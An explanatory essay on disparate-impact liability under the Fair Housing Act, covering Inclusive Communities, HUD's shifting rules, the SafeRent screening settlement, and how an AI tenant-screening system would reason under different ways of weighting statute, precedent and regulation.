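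### How a score can disadvantage a group without using race

In law, disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of race. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages one group without a good enough justification, regardless of intent.

In a hypothetical case, 100 white and 100 Black people apply for apartments, and their scores depend on credit history. The system accepts 80 percent of applicants with a good credit record and 20 percent of those with a poor one, whatever their race.

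| Credit record | White applicants | Accepted | Black applicants | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80 | 64 | 50 | 40 |
| Poor | 20 | 4 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 68 | 100 | 50 |

Two applicants with the same credit record have the same chance of acceptance, but the system accepts 68 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants is about 74 percent of the rate for white applicants. Federal guidelines on hiring treat a ratio below 80 percent as a warning sign, though housing law has no fixed threshold.

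The gap alone does not make the score illegal, because the landlord may need the score to predict who will pay the rent. But suppose many applicants with poor credit hold housing vouchers, so a public agency pays most of their rent directly to the landlord. If the system took vouchers into account, it might accept 60 percent of applicants with poor credit without increasing unpaid rent. It would then accept 76 white and 70 Black applicants. A landlord who knew this and kept the old score would be rejecting people for no business reason.

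### What Congress wrote

Congress passed the Fair Housing Act in April 1968, days after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. The Act makes it illegal to refuse to rent, "or otherwise make unavailable or deny, a dwelling to any person because of race". The same provision covers other grounds, such as religion, and a separate one covers mortgages. Neither mentions disparate impact. The words "because of race" suggest a racial motive, but a tenant-screening score can make a home unavailable without anyone having one.

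In 1988 Congress extended the Act to families with children and disabled people, and gave the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) the power to issue rules. It also added three exemptions, which let appraisers consider factors other than race and the other protected characteristics, let landlords reject people convicted of making or dealing illegal drugs, and let governments set reasonable limits on how many people live in a home. Congress did not change the words "because of". By then, all nine federal appeals courts that had considered the question had held that the Act covered disparate impact.

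### *Inclusive Communities*

The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015). Texas distributed federal tax credits to developers of low-income housing. A nonprofit showed that 92 percent of the Dallas homes built with these credits were in areas where white people were a minority, and argued that this kept the city segregated. The Court had to decide whether the nonprofit could sue without proving that officials meant to discriminate.

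Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the Fair Housing Act could cover unintentional discrimination. He thought "otherwise make unavailable" referred to the results of an action. The Court had read similar words in the employment statute that way in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a company required manual workers to have a high school diploma but could not show that the job needed one. Kennedy also inferred Congress's approval from the 1988 amendments, because Congress had known about the nine appeals court rulings and kept the wording. He argued that the exemptions in those amendments would have been pointless if the Act covered only intentional discrimination. A landlord who rejects a drug dealer for dealing drugs is not rejecting him because of his race, so the landlord would have needed no exemption.

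Justice Alito answered for the four dissenters that "because of" refers to a person's reason for acting. He noted that most of the players chosen in the first round of the 2015 National Football League draft belonged to racial minorities, but nobody would say that teams passed over white players because of their race. He also gave a different account of the 1988 amendments. Shortly before they passed, the Reagan administration had told the Supreme Court that the Act banned only intentional discrimination, and Reagan repeated this view when he signed them. Senator Orrin Hatch had remarked that the bill did not take a side on the question and that the Supreme Court would have to decide it. Alito concluded that the exemptions were a compromise that protected a few practices and left the larger dispute unresolved.

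The 1988 amendments are better evidence of Congress's view than legislative silence usually is, because a committee report discussed the appeals courts' rulings and Congress passed the law knowing about them. But the amendments show more clearly that Congress tolerated the courts' reading than that it approved of it. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute, but it has never done the same for housing.

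Kennedy also limited the ruling. A tenant must show that a particular policy caused the gap, and the Act forbids only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". These limits partly answer Alito's worry about cases like one from St. Paul, Minnesota. Landlords there used disparate impact to fight the city's enforcement of its housing code, including its rules on rats, arguing that repairs would raise rents. The nonprofit in the Texas case lost under these limits in 2016, after the case returned to the trial court.

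### HUD's changing rule

HUD issued its first general rule on disparate impact in 2013, under Barack Obama. The rule set out three steps, which would apply to the landlord's score as follows:

1. The tenant proves that the score causes a discriminatory effect, here a gap between 68 and 50 percent.
2. The landlord proves that the score is necessary for a substantial and legitimate purpose, such as avoiding unpaid rent.
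3. The tenant can still win by proving that another method would serve that purpose with a less discriminatory effect. The version that counts vouchers would probably qualify.

Alito was suspicious of the timing because HUD proposed the rule 43 years after the Act and nine days after the Supreme Court had agreed to hear the St. Paul case. The government replied that HUD had already been applying disparate impact to individual complaints for years.

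Under Donald Trump, HUD rewrote the rule in 2020 to make cases harder to bring. National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act* (2026) explains that a tenant would have had to show, among other things, that the policy was unnecessary to achieve a legitimate objective and that its effect was significant. A federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the new version before it took effect. Under Joe Biden, HUD restored the 2013 test in 2023. Insurers had been challenging that test for a decade, but a federal trial court ruled for HUD later that year, according to Mondaq's *HUD Proposes To Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule*. The insurers appealed.

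In April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order argues that the law should guarantee equal opportunity, not equal outcomes, and that liability for unequal results creates a presumption of discrimination that is almost impossible to rebut. It told agencies to review their rules.

HUD (2026) responded in January by proposing to delete its rule and leave the subject to the courts. It pointed out that judges no longer have to defer to its reading of the Act after *Loper Bright*. It allowed 30 days for comments instead of its usual 60, partly because it had already reviewed about 56,000 comments on the earlier versions. It is hard to see why the public interest required haste if, as HUD claimed, deleting the rule would not affect anyone's rights or obligations. HUD also described its rules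 as presuming discrimination whenever outcomes differ, but the first step of the 2013 test requires the tenant to prove that a practice caused the difference.

In August 2026 HUD proposed a similar change to its rules for organizations that receive its funding. By late November it had not finalized its January proposal, so the 2023 rule was still in force. Other agencies have moved faster. In September the Small Business Administration deleted its own disparate-impact provisions, effective immediately and without first taking comments, under the exemption for rules about loans and grants (National Law Review's *SBA Drops Disparate Impact but Says Workforce Data Can Still Prove Intent*).

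The executive order instructs agencies, so it affects who enforces the law but does not change landlords' legal duties to their tenants. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports that HUD now prioritizes claims of intentional discrimination. Tenants can still sue under *Inclusive Communities*. A client note from the law firm Nixon Peabody, *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026), advises landlords to keep checking their policies even if HUD withdraws the rule.

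### *Louis v. SafeRent*

In 2021, Mary Louis, a Black woman who used a housing voucher, applied for an apartment in Massachusetts. Fortune (2024) reports that she received an email saying a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy. The service relied partly on an algorithm from SafeRent Solutions, a national screening company. Louis and another applicant, Monica Douglas, sued in 2022, arguing that the screening score ignored vouchers and disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants who used them. According to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented them, public agencies pay over 73 percent of a voucher holder's rent on average, and landlords could not adjust the score to reflect this.

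In July 2023 the judge rejected most of SafeRent's request to dismiss the case and held that the law applied to the screening company even though it was not the landlord (NCLC's *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al*). The parties then settled for $2.275 million. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) covers two groups whom landlords in the state had turned down because of their scores: voucher holders of any race, and Black and Hispanic voucher holders.

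SafeRent also agreed to restrict its use of scores and recommendations for five years. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant does not hold a voucher. SafeRent admitted no fault and maintains that its scores are lawful. The claims never went to trial, and the judge decided only that the terms were fair to the people covered, so an AI system should not treat the settlement as a ruling that such scores break the law.

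### The three sources on the five tests

The ratings below are rough judgments about the Act, the Supreme Court's ruling and the HUD rule in force in late 2026.

| Test | Fair Housing Act | *Inclusive Communities* | HUD's 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Strong: Congress passed it | Moderate: Congress kept the wording but never endorsed disparate impact in the text | Moderate: Congress gave HUD power to make rules, without mentioning disparate impact |
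| Accountability | Strong: voters elect Congress | Weak: justices serve for life | Strong: the president can dismiss the HUD secretary |
| Reversibility | Moderate: repeal needs a new statute | Moderate: Congress can amend the Act but rarely overrides the Court | Strong: a new administration can repeal it after taking comments |
| Participation and reasons | Moderate: Congress held hearings but left the main dispute open | Moderate: both sides argued and the justices gave reasons, but most landlords and tenants took no part | Strong: HUD reviewed 10,113 comments |
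| Political equality | Moderate: states have equal votes in the Senate | Weak: the justices represent nobody | Weak: organized groups have more influence over rules |

HUD's rule does better than the ruling on three tests, but the ruling would still apply if HUD repealed the rule. The ruling is therefore tenants' most durable federal protection against disparate impact, even though its democratic credentials are the weakest.

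The first row depends on whether Kennedy or Alito read the Act correctly. If Kennedy did, the ruling carries out a choice Congress made, and its authorization is nearly as strong as the Act's. If Alito did, five justices added a kind of liability that Congress had not approved, and HUD had no power to write rules enforcing it.

### What the AI system would do

Under equal deference, the system would treat the Act, the ruling and HUD's rule as binding. It would compare acceptance rates by race, which it might have to estimate from names and addresses because landlords often do not record race. It would also check whether the score predicts unpaid rent and look for an alternative. Once it found that counting vouchers worked as well and narrowed the racial gap, it would decline to use the old score. If HUD deleted its rule as proposed, the system would reach the same result under *Inclusive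 Communities*, but it would have to look to the courts for details such as who must prove that an alternative exists.

Source weighting gives a much less certain answer. The system would give most weight to the statute, but the justices disagreed about what the statute means. If the system discounted their ruling, it would have to interpret "because of race" for itself. It might reach Alito's reading and keep the old score, which would expose the landlord to a lawsuit, or give the 1988 exemptions enough weight to reach Kennedy's. Either way, the judgment of unelected justices would have been replaced by that of a developer's software, which has weaker democratic credentials than they do.

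Under the middle position, the system would obey the same limits as under equal deference. The two positions differ when the law leaves the landlord a choice. Suppose one lawful score accepts 76 white and 70 Black applicants, while another accepts 75 and 73 but leaves the landlord with slightly more unpaid rent. The law might not require the second score, because it serves the landlord's purpose less well. A system that also took its values from all three sources equally might still press the landlord to use the second score, since the ruling and HUD's rule both treat an avoidable racial gap as a harm.

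Under the middle position, the system would give those two sources less weight as evidence of what the public wants, because the justices split five to four and HUD's policy has changed with each administration. Both sides in *Inclusive Communities* accepted that the Act bans intentional discrimination, so the system could treat opposition to intentional discrimination as a widely shared value. It would explain the cost and the racial effect of each score and let the landlord choose. This respects the public's disagreement about disparate impact, but the applicants who would lose an apartment have no say in the choice.

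### Where other law changes the answer

State law can remove most of the disagreement. California's fair housing statute expressly bans practices with a discriminatory effect, regardless of intent, unless the person using them can justify them, so even a system that gave precedents and regulations little weight would have to test the score there. Massachusetts bans discrimination against tenants who use housing vouchers, so an applicant there may have a claim without showing a racial gap. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable (NFHA 2026).

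The current rule in credit law is the opposite. In April 2026 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule ending disparate-impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and it took effect on 21 July. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others are challenging the rule in court but did not ask the judge to suspend it in the meantime. Written arguments will continue into January 2027 (Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*). The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Act covers disparate impact.

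Under equal deference, an AI system in a state without its own rule would have to test a credit score for disparate impact when it chose tenants or approved mortgages, because the Fair Housing Act covers both. It would not have to do so when it approved car loans.
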